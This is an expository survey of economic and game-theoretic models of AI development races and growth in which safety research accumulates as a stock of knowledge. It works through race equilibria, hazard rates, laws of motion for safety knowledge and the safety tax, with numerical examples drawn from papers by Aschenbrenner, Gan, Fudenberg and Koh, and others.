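# Models of AI races and growth in which safety knowledge accumulates

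## Safety research as a stock of knowledge

Researchers have formally modelled competition to build advanced artificial intelligence since at least 2013. In a typical model, a few developers each choose how fast to move or how careful to be, and their choices together determine the chance of a catastrophe that would ruin all of them. Growth economists have studied the related question of whether a society that keeps inventing things becomes more or less likely to destroy itself. Several recent papers draw on both traditions and treat safety research as a stock of knowledge that accumulates, so that a result found this year lowers the danger from systems built much later. In some of these models, rivals race less as the stock grows, and in others they don't, partly because "racing less" can mean different things.

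A safety effort can provide a flow of protection or add to a stock of knowledge. Suppose a company pays twenty people to watch a new AI system during its first weeks in use and to shut it down if something looks wrong. This precaution is a flow because it protects only for as long as the company pays, and the next system needs its own twenty people. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Aschenbrenner, 2019) gives "permissive action links" as an example of safety technology. These devices block a nuclear weapon from detonating unless the operator enters a secret code. Their design is part of a stock, because every new warhead needs its own device but nobody has to invent the device again.

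*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) includes in the stock of AI safety knowledge the methods for aligning models with their developers' intentions, seeing what happens inside them, and testing them. Real safety work mixes stock and flow. For example, devising a good test adds to the stock, while running it on this month's model is a flow. Treating safety knowledge as a stock assumes that methods that work on today's systems will still work, at least in part, on stronger ones.

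The idea of knowledge as a reusable stock comes from growth theory. Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, argued that instructions differ from ordinary goods because, once somebody has paid to create them, people can reuse them at no further cost. Economists call such goods nonrival because one person's use leaves no less for anyone else. Jones (2019), in *Paul Romer*, illustrates this with oral rehydration therapy, a recipe of water, sugar and salts that saves children with diarrhoea and does not run short as more parents use it. Patents and secrecy can still keep others from using a nonrival good, and Romer's firms invest in research because they can keep part of the benefit. Jones's main change to the theory was to let new ideas become harder to find as the stock grows. Aschenbrenner used this framework to model an economy with two stocks, one of ideas for consumption and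 one of ideas for safety.

### A race with a single decision

The best-known model of an AI race, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), does not include a stock of safety knowledge. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. Its project then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The winner gets 1 if its project succeeds, and everybody gets 0 if there is a disaster. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − e, where e measures "enmity". At e = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

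In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose all teams have the same s, and one considers lowering its s by a small amount ε.

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning rather than losing is worth s × e, the chance that the project goes well times the gap between winning and watching a rival win. So the gain is εse/μ.
- In the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, a disaster is now more likely by ε. So the cost is ε/n.

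The team stops cutting safety when the two are equal, which gives s = μ/(en), or full safety if that is above 1. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain by changing only its own choice. An equilibrium is a prediction about self-interested behaviour, and it can be terrible for everyone. With μ = 1 and e = 1, two teams settle at s = 0.5 and face a 50 percent chance of disaster, while five teams face an 80 percent chance. Halving the enmity among the five teams lowers the chance to 60 percent.

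Information raises the chance of disaster in many cases. In this example, the chance rises from one half to two thirds if each team knows its own capability, and it is also two thirds if both capabilities are public. In the public case, the leader takes only as much care as its lead over the second team allows, so with a lead of Δ it sets s at Δ/e.

This race would usually be safer with fewer teams or less enmity. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a policy under which the winner gives away part of its profits, which makes the race safer by lowering the effective e. The model has no way for teams to learn more about safety. The closest parameter is μ, which Bova and colleagues read as the difficulty of building the AI relative to the difficulty of making it fully safe. A field that had learned easy ways to make systems safe would have a high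 μ and a low chance of disaster, but μ is a constant that the teams cannot change.

Besides omitting learning, the model ties the safety level s to a single project, so the care that losing teams took protects nobody, and there is no later system to inherit what the winner found out. The model also has no time dimension. A team cannot wait a year for better methods or respond when a rival slows down, and research done early is worth no more than research done late. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), by contrast, states decide in every period whether to use a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better, and their knowledge grows by chance in the meantime.

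Danger is also reduced to a single draw at the end, which leaves out the possibility that standing still is dangerous too. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) criticize much of the literature for assuming that stagnation is perfectly safe, when some risky technology may already exist.

Armstrong and colleagues note in a footnote that one could model a process over time, but they judge the simple version "enough to gain useful insights". That seems fair for their purpose, which was to isolate the temptation to cut corners. Static models are still useful for questions of that kind. For example, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) use one in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* to show how market structure, resource limits and institutions shape the split between speed and safety. But a model with a one-time choice cannot show what happens as safety knowledge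 accumulates.

### Counting danger, delay and wealth

Models that include time need a hazard rate, δ, rather than a single probability of disaster. The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that none has happened yet. Adding it up over a period gives the cumulative hazard, H. The survival probability, M = exp(−H), is the chance that the period passes without a catastrophe.

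Gan's example is a hazard of 1 percent a month for a year. The cumulative hazard is 0.12, so the survival probability is exp(−0.12), or about 0.89, and the chance of catastrophe is about 11 percent. This is less than 12 percent because a catastrophe can occur in a later month only if none has occurred before. The gap between cumulative hazard and the chance of catastrophe widens as the danger grows. For example, a 75 percent chance of catastrophe corresponds to a cumulative hazard of about 1.39.

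The same arithmetic shows why timing matters when safety knowledge accumulates. A hazard of 1 percent a month for two years gives a 21 percent chance of catastrophe. If a research finding permanently halves the hazard at the start, the chance drops to 11 percent. If the finding comes after a year, the chance is still about 16 percent, because the finding can't reduce the risk during the first year. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) makes the general point that knowledge gained early protects more of the period that follows.

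Over an unlimited future the requirement is stricter. Any constant hazard, however small, eventually drives the survival probability to zero. Aschenbrenner points out that M stays above zero forever only if the cumulative hazard is finite, so the hazard must fall towards zero fast enough. A hazard that starts at 1 percent a month and halves every year adds up to about 0.17 over all time, which leaves an 84 percent chance that the catastrophe never happens.

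Discounting means counting a benefit for less the later it arrives. The discount rate (ρ for a society, r for a firm) measures how much less. At 3 percent a year, a prize that arrives five years late loses about 14 percent of its value. Aschenbrenner weights wellbeing at each moment by both the discount factor, exp(−ρt), and the probability of surviving to enjoy it, M. If the hazard δ is constant, the two weights combine into exp(−(ρ + δ)t), so the hazard has the same effect as a higher discount rate. The hazard can easily be the larger of the two rates. A hazard of 1 percent a month is about 12 percent a year, four times a discount rate of 3 percent.

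The last tool is utility curvature, γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people grow richer. In the usual formula, the value of one more unit is proportional to c^(−γ), where c is consumption. Someone whose consumption doubles values an extra unit half as much if γ is 1, and a quarter as much if γ is 2. If γ is above 1, the total benefit from consumption has an upper limit, so a rich person near that limit would gain little from consuming more but would lose a great deal by dying.

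The choice of γ can therefore determine a model's conclusions. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) compares faster growth from AI with the extinction risk that may accompany it. When the curvature γ is above 1, a social planner tolerates very little extinction risk, however large the boost to growth. When it is 1 or below, the tolerable risk is much larger and depends more on the size of the boost.

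### What it could mean for racing pressure to ease

Racing pressure is a developer's private gain from moving faster than all developers would jointly choose. People who expect safety research to ease this pressure may have any of three outcomes in mind. Risk may fall while every developer keeps the same speed. Developers may give up less performance, time or money to reach a given level of protection. Or they may choose to slow down. Only the third outcome changes the race itself, and it does not follow from the other two.

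Making safety easier to achieve does not guarantee lower risk. In the race of Armstrong and colleagues, if each unit of safety lowered a team's score by only half a unit, the equilibrium safety level would double, and the chance of disaster in the five-team race above would fall from 80 percent to 60. But Stafford and colleagues find that making a powerful version of a technology safer can raise total risk, because it can lead a state to use that version when it would otherwise have settled for a less powerful one. They call this risk compensation. Once the technology is safe enough, further improvements always lower the total risk.

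In an invented example, risk falls even though neither lab slows down. Two labs compete for a prize worth 100, and each either races or goes slowly. For one year, a racing lab adds 1 percent a month to a hazard both labs share, while a slow lab adds nothing. If only one lab races, it takes the whole prize. Otherwise they split it. A catastrophe leaves both with nothing. A safety finding available to both labs then halves the hazard from racing.

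| | Chance of catastrophe, before → after | Expected payoff, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Both go slowly | 0% → 0% | 50 each → 50 each |
| One races | 11% → 6% | racer 89 → 94; slow lab 0 → 0 |
| Both race | 21% → 11% | 39 each → 44 each |

Before the finding, each lab does better by racing, whether the other goes slowly (89 against 50) or races (39 against 0), so both race, though both would be better off if they both went slowly. The same is true after the finding, so both labs still race at full speed, although the chance of catastrophe has almost halved. Because racing is now less dangerous, the gain from breaking a mutual promise to go slowly has grown from 39 to 44.

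Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds the same pattern in a much more detailed model, where safety knowledge accumulates month by month. Three labs divide their computing power among capability research, safety research and serving customers. In the baseline, each lab puts half its computing power into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. Gan then makes safety research 25 percent more productive, which would lower the risk to 63 percent if the labs kept the same speed. But the labs raise the capability share from 50 to 61 percent, and the risk falls only to 66 percent. They speed up even though the same amount of protection now takes less safety research.

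These numbers describe a scenario and aren't a forecast. The 75 percent comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would choose the 50 percent share. The labs also choose their research share only once, for the whole period, even though safety knowledge grows during it. That restriction may matter. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change speed at any moment, and faster safety progress favours restraint but does not rule out an all-out race.

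## How safety knowledge grows and loses value

Any model with a stock of safety knowledge needs a law of motion, an equation for how fast the stock grows. The main models use three laws. In Aschenbrenner's growth model, safety knowledge grows because scientists work on it. In Gan's models of an AI lab, it grows faster when the lab gives safety research a larger share of its computing power. In Fudenberg and Koh's race between two firms, it grows as time passes, whatever the firms do. The predicted effects of more safety spending, or of a pause in capability research, differ greatly depending on which law a model uses.

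### Ideas that get harder to find

Aschenbrenner uses the same equation for safety ideas as for ideas that raise consumption:

dS/dt = R^λ × S^φ

Here S is the stock of safety ideas, dS/dt is the rate at which new ones arrive, and R is the number of scientists working on safety. (The original uses B for the stock and S for the scientists.) The exponent λ, which is above 0 and at most 1, measures crowding. If λ is 1, twice as many scientists find twice as many ideas. If λ is 0.5, they find only about 1.4 times as many, perhaps because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent φ measures how the existing stock affects the search for new ideas. If φ is positive, old ideas help scientists find new ones. If φ is negative, each new idea takes more work than the last because scientists found the easy ones first. Aschenbrenner assumes that φ is below 1.

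That assumption determines long-run growth. Dividing both sides by S gives the growth rate of the stock, R^λ × S^(φ−1). More scientists push this rate up, and a larger stock pulls it down, because φ − 1 is negative. Suppose the number of scientists grows at a rate n. Then the first factor grows at λn, while the second shrinks at (1 − φ) times the growth rate of the stock. The growth rate settles down when the two cancel out:

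long-run growth rate of S = λn/(1 − φ)

For example, let λ be 1 and let the number of scientists grow by 1 percent a year. If φ is 0.5, the stock grows by 2 percent a year and doubles every 35 years. If φ is −1, it grows by 0.5 percent a year and takes about 140 years to double.

When a fixed fraction of people work on safety, n is the population growth rate. Aschenbrenner concludes that safety technology would stop growing if the population did. More precisely, a constant number of scientists would keep finding ideas, but the technology's percentage growth rate would fall towards zero.

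Permanently doubling the number of safety scientists has a similarly limited effect. New ideas immediately arrive 2^λ times as fast, but the larger stock of knowledge gradually brings its growth rate back to where it was. The stock ends up 2^(λ/(1−φ)) times as large as it would otherwise have been. If λ is 1, it is four times as large when φ is 0.5 and 1.4 times as large when φ is −1.

A lot depends on φ, but Aschenbrenner has no estimate of it for safety research. The model uses the same exponents for safety as for the rest of the economy, because Aschenbrenner sees no reason to think safety research is different. The evidence therefore comes from other fields. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) compares research effort with results across a range of industries, products and firms, and finds that research productivity is falling sharply. For instance,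 doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Clancy's *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* reviews this work alongside other evidence and finds the same broad pattern.

The chip figure gives a rough estimate of φ. An 18-fold increase in research effort is just over four doublings. Chip density doubles about every two years, so it doubled about twenty times over four decades. For growth to stay steady in Aschenbrenner's equation, (1 − φ)/λ must equal the number of doublings in research effort divided by the number in chip density, or about 0.2. If λ is 1, φ is about 0.8.

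The economy as a whole looks much worse. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) reports from an early version of the Bloom paper that research effort must double every 13 years to keep growth constant, an increase of about 5.3 percent a year. If we assume, for illustration, that this growth is 2 percent a year, φ is about −1.7.

These values imply very different growth rates for safety knowledge. If the number of safety researchers grows by 10 percent a year, the stock of safety ideas would eventually double every year and a half with the chip figure, but would take more than 18 years to double with the economy-wide figure.

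Safety research could be near either value, or outside the range. Chip designers also had an agreed measure of progress, which safety researchers lack. The data give only the ratio (1 − φ)/λ, so we can't tell from them whether productivity fell because ideas got harder to find or because researchers got in each other's way. Still, the evidence makes it hard to defend a model in which a fixed number of researchers keeps knowledge growing at the same percentage rate forever.

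### A lab that divides its compute

Gan's models replace scientists with compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity that a lab uses. They cover a "takeoff period", which starts with an AI that fully automates software engineering and ends with an AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Capability, F, rises from 0 to 1 over this period.

At full speed the takeoff lasts 18 months. The lab's compute, K, doubles every six months, so it grows eightfold over the period. The lab puts 50 percent into capability research, 5 percent into safety research and 45 percent into serving customers. If x is the share for capability research, capability advances according to

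dF/dt = p(F) × √(xK)

The square root means that four times as much compute makes research only twice as fast. The term p(F) is the productivity of research done with a model of capability F, and it rises tenfold over the takeoff because better models help build their successors. More compute and better models make capability research 28 times as fast by the end, so the lab needs about 15 months for the first half of the capability range and only three for the second. Halving the lab's capability share to 25 percent slows the takeoff surprisingly little, from 18 months to 22.1.

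Safety knowledge follows its own equation:

dS/dt = σ(F) × y(s)

The safety yield, σ(F), is the knowledge that a month of research adds when safety gets its usual 5 percent of compute. In the baseline it is the same at every capability level. The learning multiplier, y(s), adjusts for the actual safety share, s:

y(s) = ½ + ½ × √(s/5%)

The first half of this learning needs no dedicated compute. Gan's example is what a lab learns from studying the models it has already deployed. The second half needs compute and has diminishing returns.

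| Safety share of compute | 0% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 55% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of learning | 0.5 | 1 | 1.21 | 1.5 | 2.16 | 2.74 |

Quadrupling the safety share from 5 to 20 percent therefore makes learning only 1.5 times as fast. Even a lab that did only safety research would learn less than three times as fast as usual.

Another difference is that Aschenbrenner measures the stock by counting ideas, while Gan's S measures the protection it gives. Adding 0.69 to S halves the hazard at any given capability and pace of development. In Aschenbrenner's model, halving the hazard takes a fixed percentage increase in the number of ideas, if nothing else changes. So adding the same amount to S every month corresponds to steady percentage growth in Aschenbrenner's number of ideas.

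### Where the numbers come from

Nobody has measured the safety yield, so Gan infers it from a judgment about risk. The takeoff at full speed has a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, a cumulative hazard of 1.386. Gan assumes that a 12-month pause at the start, with safety research continuing as usual, would lower the chance to 40 percent, a cumulative hazard of 0.511. The pause itself adds 0.018 to the hazard, because the first model is slightly dangerous even while the lab waits. The year of research must therefore cut the remaining hazard from 1.386 to 0.493, or to about 36 percent of its original level. That takes 1.03 units of knowledge, or 0.086 a month, which means each month of ordinary safety research removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard.

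The yield depends on the proportion of the hazard that the pause removes, and hardly at all on the full-speed risk of 75 percent. If that risk were 25 percent and the pause cut the hazard in the same proportion, the yield would be the same. The yield would be lower if a year of safety research achieved much less than assumed here.

The 18 months and the 40 percent are judgments from the same worked example as the 75 percent, in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026). The 40 percent originally described a system in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. Gan chose to treat that system as a 12-month pause. Gan also assumed the compute shares, the six-month doubling time and the learning multiplier.

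Some of these values are loosely based on data. Gan notes that Anthropic's spending on compute doubled about every six months from mid-2025 to mid-2026, and calls this a fast case. The length of the takeoff is much less certain. The AI Futures Project's forecasts for this period have medians of 9 to 18 months, but their 90th percentiles range from 3.6 to 15.5 years. Gan also tries a 36-month takeoff. The fitted yield barely changes, but the lab has twice as long to learn, so it finishes with about 3.0 units of knowledge instead of 1.55.

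Gan uses this scenario in four papers. Three study limits on a single lab's risk, the allocation of its compute, and a race among three labs. The fourth, *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), studies a pause agreed between two countries and assumes that the country behind learns about safety half as fast. Because the papers share the same equations and targets, agreement among them is not independent evidence that the numbers are right.

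### Safety that advances with the calendar

The simplest law makes safety depend on time alone. In the model of Fudenberg and Koh, a safety threshold, X, marks the highest capability that is free of risk:

X = X₀ + gt

Here X₀ is the threshold's starting level, t is time, and g is the fixed speed at which the threshold rises. This speed is between 0 and 1, where 1 is a firm's maximum development speed, so a firm at full speed always pulls away from the threshold. If g is 0.25, a firm that starts at the threshold and develops at full speed for a year ends up 0.75 above it. If the firm then stops, the threshold takes three more years to catch up.

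Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, uses a related rule for two rivals deciding when to deploy artificial general intelligence. The chance that the system is safe is

1 − exp(−ητ)

where τ is the time spent on safety research before deployment and η is a fixed learning rate (λ in the original). With η at 0.2 a year, one year of research gives an 18 percent chance of safety, five years give 63 percent, and ten years give 86 percent.

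The chance of failure falls by the same proportion every year, as in Gan's baseline. Tan describes this as diminishing returns because the first year cuts the chance by 18 percentage points and the tenth by only three. It is still more optimistic than assuming that each further proportional cut takes more research than the last.

Calendar-time laws make sense for a firm that relies on outside progress. Fudenberg and Koh say the threshold might represent, for example, the state of alignment research or the preparedness of institutions, and a single company may have little influence over either. The assumption is harder to accept for a whole industry or a government, because the labs together employ many of the alignment researchers. It also leaves firms no way to invest in safety, so the model can't show whether competition leads them to invest too little.

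### More effort, more compute, or a pause

| | Safety effort doubles | Compute doubles, shares stay the same | Capability research pauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | Ideas arrive up to twice as fast at first; long-run growth rate unchanged | No effect, because the model has no compute | Learning continues, and speeds up if scientists move to safety |
| Gan's baseline | Learning is 1.21 times as fast | No effect | Learning runs at 0.5 to 2.16 times its usual speed |
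| Fudenberg and Koh; Tan | No effect | No effect | Learning continues at the same speed |

The laws differ most clearly in the effort column. In Gan's baseline, a larger safety share speeds up learning for as long as the lab maintains that share. In Aschenbrenner's model the boost fades, though this takes decades when the number of scientists grows by only 1 percent a year. The difference might not matter much over an 18-month takeoff, but it would over a century.

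In Gan's model, a lab that devotes a constant 5 percent of its compute to safety has eight times as much safety compute at the end of the takeoff as at the start, yet it learns no faster. One possible explanation is that safety problems get harder at the same rate as compute grows. Similarly, on Aschenbrenner's long-run path, growth in the number of scientists just offsets the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. Gan also tests a version in which the amount of safety compute matters as well as the share. Learning is then 1.5 times as fast after a year and 1.9 times as fast after 18 months.

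Compute would matter in Aschenbrenner's model too if AI systems could do the work of safety scientists. If the effective number of scientists doubled every six months, at the same rate as Gan's compute, the stock of safety ideas would eventually double every 16 months, even with the pessimistic economy-wide value of φ. Whether AI can do this work well may therefore matter more than the exact value of φ.

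Safety knowledge keeps growing during a pause under all three laws, but in Gan's model its speed of growth depends on what happens to the compute that capability research no longer uses. The table shows what a 12-month pause adds in the baseline.

| Use of compute during the pause | Knowledge added | Later hazard, compared with no pause |
|---|---|---|
| Safety keeps its 5% share | 1.03 | 36% |
| Safety also gets the capability share | 2.23 | 11% |
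| Customers get everything | 0.52 | 60% |

These figures leave out the danger of the pause itself. The last row depends entirely on the assumption that half of ordinary learning needs no dedicated compute. If no learning needed dedicated compute, it would continue at full speed and Gan's law would become a calendar-time law. If all learning needed it, the lab would learn nothing during a pause that gave all compute to customers. Gan lists the one-half among the assumed inputs, so no measurement supports it.

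Aschenbrenner's equation allows a much larger response than Gan's multiplier, which can never exceed 2.74. If 5 percent of scientists worked on safety and a pause moved all the others to it, new safety ideas would at first arrive 20 times as fast with λ at 1, and 4.5 times as fast with λ at 0.5. Gan's limit may be more realistic for a sudden change, since a lab can reassign chips overnight but can't come up with good experiments that quickly.

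### Knowledge that fits only weaker models

In the baseline versions of all these models, safety knowledge never loses value, which is a strong assumption for AI. A lab might learn to catch deception by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. If later models do most of their reasoning in a form that people can't read, much of that knowledge becomes useless, even though nobody has forgotten it.

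Gan models this by adding a loss to the growth equation:

dS/dt = σ(F) × y(s) − d × (dF/dt) × S

The new parameter, d, sets how much knowledge the lab loses as capability rises. After an increase in capability of ΔF, a fraction exp(−d × ΔF) of the old knowledge still works. Gan's example sets d at 0.69, so that half of what the lab knows at the start of the takeoff still works at the end. The one-half is illustrative, not based on data about how well safety methods transfer.

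Safety knowledge loses value with progress in capability, not with time. A lab that pauses capability progress therefore keeps the full value of its knowledge until it resumes.

With Gan's other inputs unchanged, the equation implies that safety knowledge grows for most of the takeoff and peaks at about 1.05 units around month 16. Capability then rises so fast that old knowledge loses value more quickly than the lab can replace it, so the stock shrinks just as the lab's models become most dangerous. By month 18 the stock is down to about 0.94 units, compared with 1.55 if nothing were lost.

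Early research loses the most value. A year of ordinary safety research before the takeoff begins adds 1.03 units of knowledge, which would normally remove 64 percent of the final model's hazard. If half of that knowledge is lost before the final model is built, the research removes only 40 percent.

Progress in capability may also help safety research, because researchers can use stronger models as assistants and can study dangerous behaviour directly once it appears. In another version, Gan lets the safety yield triple over the takeoff, with no loss of old knowledge. The stock reaches 2.13 units by the end, 37 percent more than in the baseline. The gain is small because capability stays low for most of the 18 months, and the best research conditions last only a few weeks.

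The other models have no such loss, but the same stock of safety knowledge can still protect less over time. In Aschenbrenner's model, a safety idea works forever, but the hazard also rises with total consumption, so a society that stopped adding safety ideas while its economy grew would become less safe. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the threshold never falls, but only systems below it are completely protected. Once a firm moves above the threshold, the hazard depends on the distance between them and can rise if that distance widens, even while safety research advances.

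## How the stock lowers risk and the cost of safety

Safety knowledge can reduce danger in two ways. It can make each system less dangerous, as when developers learn to avoid a fault in all later systems. It can also make a given level of safety cheaper, in which case risk falls only if developers choose to buy more safety. Models of the first effect need a hazard function, a formula that gives the hazard rate at each moment, while models of the second need a formula for the cost of safety.

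### State risk and transition risk

Hazard functions differ in whether danger comes from having a technology or from advancing it. State risk accrues with time spent at a given level of technology. Transition risk, which some papers call "step risk", comes from moving to a new level and depends on how far technology moves. The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew this distinction in 2014. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) gives asteroid strikes as an example of state risk, because the danger adds up for as long as people cannot prevent them. Its example of transition risk is the creation of the first superintelligent AI, which would be a single dangerous event.

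An AI lab faces both kinds of risk. Gan classifies the chance that a model already in use will act against its developers' intentions as a state risk, since every extra month gives the model more opportunities to do so. Training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows is a transition risk.

Suppose a lab's next advance carries a total transition hazard of 0.12, and the lab faces a state hazard of 1 percent a month until it finishes. If the advance takes a year, the cumulative hazard is 0.24 and the chance of catastrophe is 21 percent. If it takes two years, the cumulative hazard is 0.36 and the chance of catastrophe is 30 percent. Going slowly raises the risk here because the lab learns nothing about safety along the way.

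### Three hazard functions

Aschenbrenner makes the hazard depend on what the whole economy produces:

δ = δ₀ × C^ε × Z^(−β)

Here C is total consumption, Z is the total output of safety goods (H in the original), and δ₀ is a constant. Safety goods include pollution control, arms treaties and the containment equipment that keeps engineered viruses inside a laboratory. The exponents ε and β measure how strongly consumption raises the hazard and how strongly safety lowers it. If ε is 0.4, doubling consumption raises the hazard by 32 percent. If β is 0.3, doubling safety output lowers the hazard by 19 percent, and halving the hazard takes ten times as much safety output.

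The stock of safety ideas, S, acts through safety output, Z, which is the number of safety workers multiplied by S^α. The exponent α measures how much ideas raise each worker's output. If α is 1, doubling the stock lets the same workers produce twice as much safety. But ideas reduce risk only when workers apply them, so a society with excellent safety knowledge and no safety workers would still be in great danger.

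Other formulas can link consumption to risk. In one version of *The Economics of p(doom)*, the hazard is proportional to the logarithm of consumption, so steady economic growth raises the hazard by the same amount every year. In another, the hazard levels off as consumption grows. Neither formula includes safety, and under both, a society that grows forever eventually suffers a catastrophe.

Gan's function depends on AI capability, F, and includes both kinds of risk:

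δ = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × exp(−S)

The term h(F) is the state hazard of a model at capability F, and k(F) is the transition hazard per unit of capability gained. Multiplying k(F) by the speed of progress, dF/dt, gives a monthly rate. Safety knowledge scales down the sum of the two hazards.

At the end of the full-speed takeoff, the hazard without any safety knowledge would be 5.6 a month, half of it state hazard and half transition hazard. By then the lab has 1.55 units of safety knowledge, which reduce the hazard to 1.20 a month. A month at that level would still carry a 70 percent chance of catastrophe.

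An extra year of ordinary safety research before the takeoff would multiply the hazard rate at every later point in Gan's scenario by exp(−1.03), or about 0.36. The final rate would be 0.43 a month, which gives a 35 percent chance of catastrophe over a month. A second extra year would reduce the hazard rate to 13 percent of its original level.

Gan assumes that knowledge reduces state and transition hazard in the same proportion, but real safety methods may not. For example, a system that catches misbehaviour in deployed models may do little about surprises during training. If the extra year of research reduced only the state hazard, the later total would fall to 68 percent of its original level instead of 36 percent.

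In the model of Fudenberg and Koh, the hazard is zero up to the safety threshold, X. Above it,

δ = j + f(F − X)

where j is a possible jump in the hazard at the threshold, and f is a function that starts at zero and can rise with distance. They require f to be concave, which means that each further step above the threshold adds no more hazard than the step before. Their hazard is pure state risk, so a firm that stops above the threshold remains in danger until safety catches up.

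Suppose j is 2 percent a year and each unit of distance above the threshold adds 10 percentage points, where a unit is the progress a firm makes in a year at full speed. A firm half a unit above the threshold then faces a hazard of 7 percent a year. If safety progress raises the threshold by half a unit, that hazard disappears. For a firm three units above, the same rise only lowers the hazard from 32 to 27 percent. A firm below the threshold already faces no hazard, but the rise lets it develop further without risk.

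The exponential form makes most sense if safety consists of many imperfect layers, each stopping a fraction of the failures that get past the others. The threshold form suits a danger that one adequate safeguard removes entirely, but for advanced AI a hazard of exactly zero is hard to believe and even harder to verify.

### The scale effect

In Aschenbrenner's function, economic growth can raise or lower the hazard, because a larger economy produces more consumption, which raises it, and more safety, which lowers it. The scale effect is the change in the hazard when both grow in the same proportion. It is easiest to see under a fixed allocation, in which the fractions of workers and scientists devoted to safety never change.

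In the long run, consumption per person and safety output per person then grow at the same rate, g. With the population growing at rate n, total consumption and total safety output both grow at g + n. Consumption pushes the hazard up at ε(g + n), while safety pulls it down at β(g + n). The difference is

growth rate of the hazard = (ε − β)(g + n)

As a numerical example, let g and n both be 1 percent a year, and let the hazard start at 0.1 percent a year, a benchmark Aschenbrenner takes from earlier work.

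| Exponents | Yearly change in hazard | Hazard after 1,000 years | Chance of surviving 500 years | 1,000 years | Forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.3, β = 0.4 | −0.2% | 0.01% | 73% | 65% | 61% |
| ε = 0.3, β = 0.3 | 0 | 0.1% | 61% | 37% | 0% |
| ε = 0.4, β = 0.3 | +0.2% | 0.74% | 42% | 4% | 0% |

When β is larger than ε, the hazard falls toward zero quickly enough to leave a good chance of surviving forever. When the exponents are equal, the hazard settles at a constant level, and a catastrophe is certain to happen eventually. When ε is larger, the hazard grows exponentially, though in this example it takes almost 350 years to double. The chance of surviving the first century is about 90 percent in all three cases, so the people living through it could hardly tell from their own experience which case they were in.

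Aschenbrenner suspects that ε is larger than β. The economy has grown many times over in the past century, and so, arguably, has the danger from technology. The share of output spent on preventing technological catastrophes seems to have risen from almost nothing over the same period. If β were at least as large as ε, the danger should have fallen. The argument is reasonable but weak, because Aschenbrenner could not find good data on safety spending and nobody has measured the hazard.

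If ε is larger, a fixed share of effort is not enough, and society must keep moving people into safety work. Even if nearly everyone works on safety and consumption per person stops growing, total consumption still grows with the population, at rate n, while safety output grows at g + n. The hazard then still rises if εn is greater than β(g + n). When g and n are equal, as in the table, this happens if ε is more than twice β.

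### If the exponents change

These results depend on ε and β staying constant, and there is little reason to think they will. Today's safety technologies may be much weaker than later ones, in which case β would rise. A society could also lower ε without giving up any consumption by switching to safer products that people value just as much.

Suppose the hazard follows the last row of the table for a century, and then better safety technology swaps the two exponents without a sudden jump in the hazard. The hazard peaks at 0.12 percent a year and then declines forever, and the chance of permanent survival is 49 percent. Someone who had measured both exponents perfectly during the first century, and assumed they would stay constant, would have put that chance at zero.

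This objection undermines any claim that present trends make catastrophe inevitable or survival likely. Long-run survival still requires the hazard to fall fast enough, whatever makes it fall. The objection also does little to weaken two other conclusions. Changing the share of resources devoted to safety can make a large difference to long-run risk, and growing wealth gives people a reason to increase that share, as the next section explains.

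### Making safety cheaper

Many safety methods require extra work or reduce a model's capabilities every time a developer uses them. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) argues that developers are more likely to adopt a method with a low "safety tax", meaning that it is simple to implement and does little harm to a model's general capabilities. The paper's method, which adds synthetic documents to the data used in a model's initial training, requires no new algorithm and only marginally affects general capabilities. Once researchers have found such a method, it can lower the safety tax for every later model on which it works.

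Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, give the safety tax a mathematical form. Competing developers buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety:

p = B × X_p^b

s = A × X_s^a × p^(−θ)

Here X_p and X_s are the amounts of compute used for performance and safety, p is performance, and s is the odds that a developer avoids causing a disaster. If s is 9, the odds are nine to one, or a 90 percent chance of safety. The exponents a and b (α and β in the original) measure the returns to compute, while A and B measure how productive it is. When the safety tax, θ, is positive, a more powerful system is harder to make safe.

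Solving the second equation for X_s gives the compute needed to reach a chosen level of safety:

X_s = (s × p^θ / A)^(1/a)

If a is 0.5 and θ is 1, a system with twice the performance needs four times as much safety compute to be equally safe. Doubling A cuts the safety compute needed to a quarter. Jensen and colleagues hold A constant and leave the accumulation of technology to future work, but a growing stock of safety knowledge would most naturally enter the model through A.

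Cheaper compute lowers the cost of both safety and performance, while a higher A lowers only the cost of safety. Suppose a and b are both 0.5, and a developer with a 90 percent chance of safety quadruples its compute without changing how it divides it. If θ is 0.5, the chance of safety rises to 93 percent. If θ is 1.5, it falls to 86 percent, because the extra performance creates more danger than the extra compute spent on safety removes.

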